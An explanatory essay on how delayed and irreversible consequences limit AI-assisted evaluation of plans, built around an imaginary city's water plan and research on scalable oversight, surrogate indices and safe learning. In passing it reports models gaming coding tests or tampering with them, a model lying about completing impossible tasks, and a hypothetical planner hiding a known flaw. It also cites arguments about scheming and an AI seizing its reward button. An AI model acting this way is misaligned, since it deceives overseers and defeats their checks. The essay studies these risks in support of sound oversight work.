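# Delayed and Irreversible Consequences as Limits on AI-Assisted Evaluation of Plans

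## What it means to check a plan before its results are known

People increasingly ask AI systems for work whose quality shows only years later or whose effects nobody can undo, such as a transport strategy or a codebase that a company will use for a decade. Somebody has to approve such work before its results exist. An advance check is a judgement of a plan that someone makes before seeing any of its results. Outcome feedback is what people learn later from how the plan turned out. The horizon is the time between a decision and the results that show whether it was a good one. When the horizon is long, people have to rely mostly on the advance check, and those who make it may understand the plan less well than the system that wrote it.

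An imaginary city asks an AI system for a 30-year water plan. The system proposes a dam in a valley upstream, new prices that rise with use, and a schedule for inspecting and replacing the pipes, and the city council has to vote on the plan. The AI system is the planner, and the council is the overseer, meaning the person, group or system that decides whether an AI's plan may go ahead. The council can also use assistance, meaning any help from AI systems in evaluating the plan. For example, other AI systems can criticise the plan, forecast demand, simulate a drought, or prove that the control software never opens two particular gates at once.

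### Inspecting the work and waiting for results

People can judge work by inspecting it or by waiting to see its results. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning, calls these supervising process and supervising outcomes, and gives examples of people trusting process alone. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it followed a well-understood plan and consisted of well-understood modules. Archaeologists date the first stone tools by using magnetic minerals to date the sediment around them, and they can't check their answer against any later event.

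But this kind of inspection usually relies on earlier results. Engineers understand a module largely because similar modules have worked or failed before. The council's engineers can judge the dam wall this way because people have built many dams. They have much less evidence for judging whether this dam, combined with these prices, will suit this city in the 2050s.

Waiting for results has a problem too, because they depend partly on luck. Thirty wet years would make a bad plan look good, a freak drought would make a good one fail, and the city gets only one trial. For a similar reason, *Process Orientation*, an essay on decisions at work, proposes judging each decision by whether it was right at the time, given what the person knew and could do, regardless of the outcome. That standard is fair, but it requires a judge who can tell what the right decision was, and the council may not be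 able to if the planner knows more than it does.

AI developers use both kinds of judgement when they train models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two exercises. The first is to explain opportunity cost, which has no single correct answer, so another model trained on human preferences scores the explanation. The other is to add up the primes below 20, and a few lines of code can give 1 for the correct answer, 77, and 0 for anything else.

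Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, shows the same division at a large scale. For software tasks, the developers started with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub. They kept those for which they could rebuild the project, run its tests and confirm that the known fix made failing tests pass, which left 265,617 tasks. Training rewarded the model for making the failing tests pass without breaking the others. For helpfulness, style and safety, where correctness is harder to define, the team mostly used a model trained on human preferences and AI judges that graded answers against written criteria.

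Checkable results were harder to game than judgements, but models still gamed them by looking up the published fix online, finding it in the project's version history, or tampering with the tests. Failures of judgement were harder to notice. In one audit, the preference model gave 3 or more on a five-point scale to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy, and the team made compliance a separate gate that a response had to pass before its quality counted. A council could make the same mistake with a clear, well-argued water plan that contains one fatal assumption.

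The results in such training also arrive very fast. The tests run at the end of each attempt, inside a sandbox that the developers then delete, and every original code change touched fewer than 15 files. Nobody finds out whether the fix made the codebase easier or harder to maintain five years later. Ought made the general point that it is much easier to get data for "Predicting 30-minute consequences, not 30-year consequences", and that gathering outcome data for policy and planning is somewhere between expensive and impossible. A developer who wanted to train a water planner on real results would have to wait thirty years for each data point.

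When a result comes later or nobody can measure it, developers use a proxy that they can measure now. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in medicine, science and other open-ended work, they break quality down into a checklist for each question and reward the model for satisfying it. Training pushes the model towards passing the checklist as the judge applies it, which may or may not improve the result itself.

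How much this matters depends on the task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about them. Fuzziness alone is often harmless, since people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to say exactly how. The more serious problem is with tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, which the paper calls hard to supervise. In the water plan, whether the dam's height yields the stated volume is a crisp question, and whether the prices treat large families fairly is a fuzzy one. Whether the whole plan will serve the city for three decades is probably hard to supervise, because the planner,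 the councillors and their consultants may all be wrong in the same way about how the city will grow.

### Oversight with AI help, and the capability gap

Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making limited human oversight go far enough in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) gives an example of how AI can help. A model writes an entire codebase, and a human reviewer would miss many of its subtle bugs. A second model points to a line and to an input that makes the line misbehave, so the reviewer only has to confirm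 the bug. The hope is that evaluation is easier than generation, and that AI help makes it easier still. The methods remain mostly experimental. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

The bug example is favourable because the reviewer can run the program on the suspicious input, watch it fail, and so get outcome feedback within seconds. Leike's other examples share this feature. Spectators can see who won a match without being able to play well, and a buyer can try out a smartphone without being able to build one. But if a critic system predicts that silt will fill the reservoir by 2050, the council has no comparable test to run. Leike voiced a similar doubt about economic policy, wondering whether anyone has a good system for figuring out which policy is good.

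How much the assistance has to achieve depends on the capability gap, which is how much more capable the planner is than the overseer with all its assistance. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put a number on a gap of this kind by treating oversight as a game in which one AI system tries to get something past another. They borrow the Elo rating from chess. If D is the rating of the system under oversight minus the rating of the overseer, both for that particular game, the overseer's chance of winning is

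1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

The overseer wins half the time when D is 0, about 9% of the time when D is 400, and about 91% of the time when D is −400. General ability and skill at the game are separate quantities in this scheme. More general ability improves play only within a certain range. Past that range it makes no difference, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

Engels and colleagues assume, in their analysis of chains of oversight, that the gap in general ability is positive, because otherwise a trusted overseer is already stronger than the system it oversees and oversight is unnecessary. This assumption makes sense for a contest but not for the water plan. If the council's own advisers and AI systems were better at hydrology than the planner, making the gap negative, they would probably catch a trick but still not know how much rain will fall in 2045. In a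 game, one side's loss is the other's win, whereas the council and the planner can both be wrong about the rain and both lose. The case of the stronger overseer is useful because any problem that still gets past such an overseer cannot be due to the planner's being cleverer.

### Delay and irreversibility

Long-term plans tend to combine two difficulties, delayed results and irreversible actions, though either can occur without the other. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost. The water plan includes an example of each combination.

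| | The city can undo it at an acceptable cost | The city cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Results show soon** | Trying the new prices in one district. The next bills show how much water people save, and the council can restore the old prices. | Filling the reservoir. Within weeks everyone can see the old woodland under water, and draining the valley would not bring it back. |
| **Results show late** | A maintenance schedule that replaces pipes too slowly. The extra leaks appear after ten or fifteen years, and crews can then speed up. | The choice of dam site. A long drought or slow silting may expose a bad site only after decades, when the money is gone and the city depends on the reservoir. |

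The boundaries are matters of degree. The city never gets back the water that leaked in the meantime, and whether that loss is acceptable depends on who bears it.

Paul Christiano's *low stakes alignment*, an essay about AI systems that make a long series of decisions, gives delay and irreversibility separate symbols. The latency k is the number of steps that pass before developers can retrain the system on what has happened. The stakes ρ are the largest difference that any one decision can make, assuming the system decides as it should from then on. Damage that later good decisions would repair therefore doesn't count toward ρ, which makes ρ close to a measure of irreversible harm. The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. If a bad quarterly price decision costs the city at most 100,000 euros that it can never recover, and eight quarters pass before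 a correction, the product is 800,000 euros, which a city can survive. For the dam site, ρ is so large that the damage would be unacceptable even if k were 1. Christiano also concedes that the best decision may depend on facts about which no feedback arrives for years, and in that case quick retraining does little to shorten the wait.

Many scientific mistakes have been discovered late but could still be corrected. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that it existed, and the mistake wasted effort, but the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 eventually corrected it. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with a mistaken assessment that a powerful new AI system is safe, which could lead a developer to deploy the system before anyone found the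 error.

### The plan, the planner's knowledge and the planner's conduct

A councillor who asks whether the plan is safe to approve could be asking whether the plan is good, whether the planner knows of a flaw in it, or whether the planner will behave well later. People often confuse these questions, and they can mistake a reassuring answer to one for an answer to the others.

Whether the plan is good depends on the valley, the weather and the people who will use the water, so even a perfectly honest planner can get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that safety research done by AI systems would contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the systems were not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. One reason they give is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely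 to catch.

The planner may know of a flaw and leave it out of its report. Suppose its calculations show the reservoir silting up in year 25, but it omits this because reviewers in training preferred tidy reports. There is precedent for such misreporting. According to OpenAI's own figures, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Getting a system to report what it knows is called elicitation. Even perfect elicitation would only tell the council what the planner knows. If the sediment survey was wrong and the planner believed it, elicitation would not reveal the error.

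The planner's later conduct matters most if the city leaves it in charge of the gates and the repair crews for thirty years. It could write an excellent plan and then run it badly, perhaps deliberately. Good behaviour during the review is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website that a system that understands its situation can choose what it shows in order to deceive. If the city instead builds the dam with its own engineers and switches the planner off, it hardly needs to predict the planner's conduct, but it would still want to know whether the planner had a motive to put a flaw in the drawings.

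In general terms, the council needs to know how much of a plan an overseer with AI help of their own can check before anyone carries it out, and whether even the most capable overseer would miss some failures. Yudkowsky holds that people cannot tell from a powerful AI's output whether its consequences will be good, while Christiano thinks that checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it in almost every field.

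## What delay takes away, and how far early indicators replace it

An overseer has a blind spot if some kind of flaw gets past every check it knows how to make. Outcome feedback can correct even a blind spot that nobody suspected. Say the imaginary city's works department approves one AI-written plan for laying water mains each week, and some of the plans wrongly assume that the clay under the old districts never moves. No reviewer thinks to check this. Then a main bursts, and an engineer traces the crack to the soil. The department checks its other approved plans for the same assumption, repairs what it can, and adds a question about soil to its reviews. None of this requires anyone to be as capable as the planner, because the main bursts whether or not the reviewers understood the plan.

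Delay postpones all of these steps while the approvals continue. If results take two years, the department approves 104 plans before it sees the first result. If 5% of plans share the flaw, about five of those 104 are flawed (104 × 0.05 = 5.2). The first result probably won't reveal the flaw, because 95% of plans are sound. On average the first flawed plan is the twentieth, and the department approves about five more flawed plans in the two years before it fails. About six flawed plans are therefore in force when the first main bursts. If the engineers need three bursts to see a pattern, about eight are in force by then. If results arrived within a week, the figures would be one and three.

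This assumes that the flaw stays the same. If the developers replace the planner every six months and each version has a different flaw, every lesson arrives at least eighteen months after the version it applies to was replaced.

More reviewers would not necessarily help. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on using AI help to make review cheaper, distinguishes low throughput, when overseers can't produce enough judgements within their budget, from high latency, when the judgements come too late. AI assistance can raise throughput and reduce the latency that comes from slow reviewing, but it can't shorten the time a consequence takes to appear, such as the two years the clay takes to crack a pipe.

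### The cost of delay in online learning

Online learning is the study of repeated decisions in which a learner improves by seeing results. Its usual measure of performance is regret, the difference between what the best single option would have earned over the whole run and what the learner actually earned:

R_n = max_a Σ r_t(a) − Σ r_t(a_t), with both sums running over rounds t = 1 to n.

Here r_t(a) is the reward that option a would have brought in round t, and a_t is the option that the learner chose.

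Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the cost of delay depends on whether the world holds still. In stochastic problems, each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution, and delay only adds to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δ_i G_i.

Δ_i is how much worse option i is on average than the best option, and G_i is the expected peak number of outstanding results for option i. The works department never has more than 104 results outstanding, so the extra loss stops growing no matter how many decades the department continues. The five additional flawed mains are a loss of this kind.

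Adversarial problems are those analyzed without assumptions about where the rewards come from, so they include changing environments with no opponent. If the learner makes m decisions before each result arrives, Joulani and colleagues' method runs m copies of an ordinary learner in rotation. Each copy has its result by its next turn, so it learns without delay, but from only one round in every m. If an ordinary learner's regret over n rounds is at most f(n), the m copies together have regret at most m · f(n/m). Since f often grows like √n, this bound is often √m times the bound without delay, or about ten times when m is 104.

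That upper bound turned out to be too pessimistic for learners who see only the results of their own choices. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, give the best achievable worst-case rate as √((K + d)T), ignoring logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options, d the delay and T the number of decisions. With ten options and a delay of 104, that is about 3.4 times the rate without delay.

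All these results concern long series of similar decisions in which no single loss can exceed a fixed size. They apply reasonably well to a department that lays water mains, but not to a city choosing a single dam site, because the city has no later round in which to use what it learns.

### Waiting a year for the problems to surface

To keep approvals from piling up while it waits for results, the overseer could withhold its verdict on each piece of work until that work's results are in. The AI safety writers Joe Carlsmith and Steven Byrnes disagreed about how much this would help. Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) compares using AI for research on making AI safe with using it in ordinary business. He accepted that time may show whether a business strategy made money but, like Ought, thought it hard to train an AI on results that arrive so late.

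Byrnes objected in a comment that most bad work eventually becomes obvious. A company with a bad head of marketing, for example, notices that it has no new customers. He thought work that a human must evaluate in advance was more of an edge case, such as designing a bridge, where failure is catastrophic and far in the future. He proposed a bargain that also appears in his post *Reward button alignment*. An owner gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After the withdrawal, the owner waits another year before pressing the button. During that year, lawyers and accountants look for lawbreaking, and the police or a public outcry may expose subtler problems. The owner doesn't need to be good at judging business plans. Byrnes argued that the AI doesn't need thousands of practice runs either, since people went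 to the moon without first training on moon landings.

Carlsmith asked whether Byrnes meant that almost everything except alignment and bridge-building can be evaluated by waiting for it to fail. Byrnes replied, more specifically, that almost any problem is solvable if somebody wants it solved and withholds the reward until quite sure that things have turned out well, and if the AI wants that reward and can make and carry out long-term plans.

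Byrnes seems right that an agent can aim at a distant result without having trained on many examples of it, although the moon landing did follow a series of shorter flights whose results came back within days. But his bargain relies entirely on the AI's foresight. The owner still can't tell a good plan from a bad one in advance, and only withholds the reward when a plan turns out badly. An AI that cares only about the button also has a reason to avoid scandals only if they would surface within the one-year waiting period.

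Waiting therefore works for an app, a marketing campaign or an ordinary website, where people soon notice faults without looking for them and the owner can tolerate the damage in the meantime. With a reservoir that silts up over 25 years, the council would have to wait 25 years. Byrnes assumes that the AI cannot yet manipulate the owner or seize the button, and calls the scheme a terrible plan for more powerful systems. He also warns that an AI rewarded for safety research could produce a plan that convinces the owner but doesn't work.

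### Predicting the late result from early ones

A council that cannot wait could simulate the outcome or judge the plan by an early proxy. Esposito and colleagues worked out when such early observations help a learner. In their model, the learner takes an action, immediately observes a state, and observes the loss only after the delay. For a medical treatment, the state might be the result of a check-up. If each state leads to losses with fixed probabilities, the regret rate falls to √((K + min(S, d))T), where S is the number of possible states. With ten options, five states and a delay of 104, the rate is about 2.8 times lower than it would be without observing the state. If the link between states and losses can change arbitrarily, observing the state doesn't improve the worst case.

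Even in the favourable case, the learner has to wait at first. For each state, the algorithm collects a number of finished cases equal to the length of the delay, and only then uses their average loss in place of the missing result.

Economists have the same problem with social programmes, whose effects on people's careers take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late one. Suppose researchers randomly offer job training to some people and want to know its effect on employment over nine years. Let A be the training, X what the researchers know about each person beforehand, S the early outcomes and Y the nine-year outcome. From older records that contain both S and Y, the researchers estimate

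μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average later outcome of people with background x and early outcomes s. This is the surrogate index. They compute it for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

estimated effect = E[μ(S, X) | A = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | A = 0].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who have a job after 18 months work for 70% of the nine years, and the others work for 40%. If training raises the share with a job at 18 months from 50% to 60%, its estimated effect on the share of the nine years spent working is a tenth of the 30-point difference, or 3 percentage points.

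Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment at several sites in California. After a year and a half, researchers could have used short-term employment rates to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full nine years of data.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) formally states the three assumptions the method needs. Unconfoundedness means that, among people with the same background, who gets the training is unrelated to how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy means that once researchers know a person's background and early outcomes, also knowing whether the person had the training does not help them predict the late outcome. Esposito and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, where the loss depends on the state and not on the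 action that produced it. Comparability means that the same background and early outcomes lead to the same later outcomes in the experiment as in the old records.

The works department might use the leak rate after two years to judge its repair plans. Surrogacy fails if one plan patches joints and another replaces pipes, because both can have the same leak rate at two years while the patched pipes wear out sooner. Comparability fails if the old records describe iron pipes and the new pipes are plastic.

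*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that the index can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both early and later outcomes, even if the whole effect of a treatment runs through the early outcomes. For instance, motivated people may both find jobs early and keep them. A scheme that places less motivated people in jobs would then raise early employment more than later employment, and the index would exaggerate the benefit. In the worst case, the short-term effect is positive and the long-term effect is negative, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

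### How often early indicators mislead

Online platforms probably have the most experience with early indicators, since the large ones run more than 10,000 experiments a year and can let a few run longer. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most did not consider reversals a common concern, meaning changes that look good early and turn out bad, or the other way round. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The simplest indicator, an early measurement of the quantity the company cares about, was often hard to improve on.

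The exceptions fall into recognisable groups, such as pricing and content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, and the biggest effects came from the filters against clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. An overseer with only the first month's figures would have approved the change, and analysing those figures more carefully would hardly have helped.

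A city should be cautious about trusting these indices as much as the platforms do. In this evidence, "long term" mostly means months, or occasionally a year or two. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies know less about how harmful changes develop because they tend to stop obviously bad experiments early. An index also tends to work only for changes similar to those that produced its data. The participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, at least for validating the index.

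In a well-known medical case, the indicator improved but more patients died. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, a philosophical study of the case, explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. Doctors therefore expected drugs that suppress the extra beats to save lives.

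The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the investigators randomly assigned 1,498 patients to flecainide, encainide or a placebo. All had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The drugs suppressed the extra beats. But *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that an interim analysis in 1989 found higher mortality on both drugs than on the placebo, and the investigators stopped giving patients either drug. A successor trial of a third drug, moricizine, ended in 1992 after more deaths in the treated group.

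A small trial of lorcainide, another drug against irregular heartbeats, shows the two measures side by side. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, a critique of how researchers analyse trials, gives these figures for the sixth week:

| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe arrhythmias among patients still available | 2 of 24 (8%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |
| Deaths among all patients who entered the trial | 9 of 48 (19%) | 1 of 47 (2%) |

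The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. Part of the apparent success may be due to which patients remained to be measured. By week six, half of the lorcainide group had died or dropped out, and the first row no longer included any patient killed by an arrhythmia.

The surrogate index's assumption of surrogacy failed in CAST. Two patients with equally few extra beats had different chances of survival if only one had reached that count by taking the drug, because the drug also affected the heart in ways the count did not capture. The error was exposed by a randomised comparison of deaths, which was possible because the deaths came within two years, but the council cannot run such a trial on dams.

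CAST also has limits as evidence, because final results, like early ones, need to come from comparable cases. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that only 19% of CAST patients had had an artery reopened by catheter and another 19% a bypass, and that guidelines later extended the warning to other heart conditions without relevant data.

### Optimising a plan against the indicator

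So far, the plans were made before the indicator was used to measure them. A planner with access to the indicator can search for plans that score well on it, but the search also favours plans whose scores are too high by mistake. Suppose that an indicator equals a plan's true value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, half of the amount by which a plan's score exceeds the average is then error. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, that plan's score will be about 4.6 standard deviations of true value above the average, while its true value will be about 2.3 above. On average, the council still gets a better plan than it would by choosing at random.

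Worse results are possible when the planner finds a way to raise the score without raising the value. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a company that notices that people who are active seven days after a change tend to be active after sixty days too. The company then sends everybody a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day sixty as it did when people came back for their own reasons. The index was accurate for changes that nobody had designed to raise it.

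In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable after the first month from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy optimised directly on revenue from the first one to six months, however, did not detectably outperform the status quo. This is some evidence that a well-built index can be a much better target than a raw early figure. But the index's builders had 18-month results to learn from, and a planner under stronger pressure to score well might still find its weak points.

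An AI critic could help the council by listing ways a water plan might lower the two-year leak rate without making the pipes last. The council could then ask for measurements that distinguish patching from replacement. The AI could also combine far more early signals than a human analyst would, which makes it more plausible that together they capture the plan's whole effect. The workshop participants were wary of elaborate indices, however, because managers couldn't see why an index had changed. AI also can't supply the completed cases that would show how two-year leak rates relate to a network's condition after thirty years. The council needs records of pipes laid at least thirty years ago, under plans that no AI had optimised.

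## What irreversibility takes away, and when asking for help restores it

The city's works department could tolerate a few flawed plans because it learned from each burst main and crews could repair the damage. Suppose the city has now built its dam and lets the planner decide each week how to set the spillway gates, which release surplus water. Most mistakes would only waste some water, but a few would let a flood run over the top of the dam and wash it away, and no later decision could make up for that.

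If the planner avoids disaster with probability 0.999 each week, its chance of getting through 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

The weekly chances of survival multiply even if one week affects the next, as long as each is the chance of getting through that week given that the dam is still standing when the week begins. For the dam to have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 weeks, its weekly risk of failure would have to be about one in 100,000.

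Two planners with the same average success rate can have different chances of avoiding an irreversible loss. Suppose one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the dam every week, while the other runs no risk in 999 of 1,000 weeks and is certain to destroy it in the remaining one. Both have an average weekly success rate of 0.999, but the first has a 37% chance of keeping the dam for all 1,000 weeks and the second has none. The measures of regret in online learning described earlier add up gains and losses round by round, so the two planners would score equally well on them.

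### How long a test would have to run

The city could try to establish the planner's failure rate before handing over the gates. If the true rate were p, the chance of n trials without a failure would be (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so about 3/p failure-free trials would show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. At one trial a week, showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials, or about 58 years, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 5,800 years. The city also can't run these trials on the real dam, because a failed trial would destroy it.

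The same arithmetic applies to flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Someone testing a single copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing bugs along the way hardly helps, because the common ones turn up first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. They extrapolated from the bug records of six programs, generously assuming that each would keep improving at the same rate, and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

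Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a long run without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and has watched the system work for a time t₀, the chance that it will last a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so fifty-eight faultless years at the gates would justify only even odds that the next fifty-eight would be faultless too. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this limit to the scarcity of evidence, not to weak statistical methods. An overseer with much better AI help would therefore face the same limit if its only evidence were the record of faultless weeks.

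A more confident conclusion has to come from other knowledge, such as an understanding of the design or experience with similar systems. But a good track record is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for development methods that would give a planner whose ten previous dams had all survived a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) chance, or about 92%, of succeeding with the next. Even that figure assumes the next dam is as similar to the others as they were to one another.

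Simulation is a partial solution. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be tested to their standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. At that speed, a computer could run 3,000 simulated weeks at the gates in five minutes, and other AI systems could invent the storms. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but pointed out that the doubt is then whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results can be trusted. For example, if none of the simulated storms jams the gates with floating trees, even a million successful trials won't show what would happen if one did.

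They also denied having proposed one numerical limit for all systems. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can gather about it. A protection system with a few lines of code is very different from air traffic control.

### An agent that can ask for help

Trial and error fails when an error is irreversible. For example, an agent using it could learn which actions destroy a dam only by destroying one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor instead.

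In each round t, the agent sees an input x_t, such as the water level and the weather forecast. It then either chooses an action y_t or queries the mentor. The mentor has a fixed policy π, meaning a rule that gives an action for every input. When the agent asks, it learns the mentor's action for the current input and takes it. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs, and its regret after T rounds is

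R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t),

which is the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic, since people can see whether a dam has broken but not how likely it was to break.

The aim is for the regret to approach zero in longer and longer runs, while the agent asks in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. To ask less often, it has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalisation, which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input:

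|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The right-hand side is a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. If the mentor opened one gate when 40 millimetres of rain were forecast, opening one gate should be nearly as safe at 41. The assumption would fail if the forecast were the only input and a gate were frozen shut on the second occasion. It could still hold if the input included the state of the gates, because the two inputs would then be far apart.

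The first result is that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret of any algorithm whose share of queries shrinks towards zero approaches 1 as the run gets longer. Unless an agent keeps asking for help at a steady rate, there are environments where the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This remains true even if the inputs arrive at random and the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

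The proof divides the inputs into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help in any other. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and an L of 1, and that the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query, so the agent has to guess there and gets it wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Local generalisation limits the average risk of a wrong guess to one in 40,000, but together the wrong guesses reduce the agent's chance of survival to about e^−11.25, or one in 77,000.

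The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a class of policies that the agent knows beforehand and that is simple enough to learn. Learning theory has two measures of this:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. If it is finite, the result holds as long as the inputs are smooth, which means that no narrow range of inputs is much more likely than it would be if all inputs were equally likely.
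- The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent who picks the inputs one at a time can force on even the best learner. If it is finite, the result holds for any sequence of inputs.

The class of all rules of the form "open the gates when the water passes a certain level" has a VC dimension of only 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep choosing levels closer and closer to the unknown threshold.

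Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero if either condition holds. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor, which limits how often the agent is wrong. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar enough situation, and asks the mentor if not. This limits how much harm a wrong action can do. The agent thus learns what is dangerous without trying it or waiting for results.

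### When an action changes everything that follows

This first model measures only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, and it evaluates the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, even though a real gate decision changes the water level for the next one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to agents whose actions change their later situation and who have to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe.

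Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and the agent can't know in advance which is which. Some older definitions of regret only measure whether the agent does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in Hell succeeds, because every action there gives the same reward. Plaut and colleagues instead start the mentor and the agent in the same state and let each follow its own path. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the regret is almost as large as it could be.

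Under the same conditions on the mentor's policy, and with local generalisation applied to how actions change the state, they proved that the total regret and the number of queries both grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The result holds for an agent that never gets to start again, and the number of possible states can be infinite. This guarantee on reward is weaker than the earlier one on survival, because the total regret may keep growing as long as the average per round approaches zero.

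The improvement can also be extremely slow. The bounds on both quantities grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features, halving the bound on the share of queries requires a run about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do. They also suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of queries considerably.

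### What the mentor doesn't know

All these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 40% chance of keeping the dam for thirty years, an agent with a 39% chance has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes trivial if the mentor's chance of survival approaches zero. They think high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses that have no such mentor.

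The planner may well be able to get help with the gates from an engineer who has run similar dams for decades and knows what to do in most storms. The planner could learn from her and call her when something looks unfamiliar. But if no one can foresee that the valley will silt up in 25 years, the planner can ask her about every detail of the dam site, follow every answer and have zero regret even though the reservoir fails. The planner would also gain nothing from learning to decide without her, because the city chooses a site only once.

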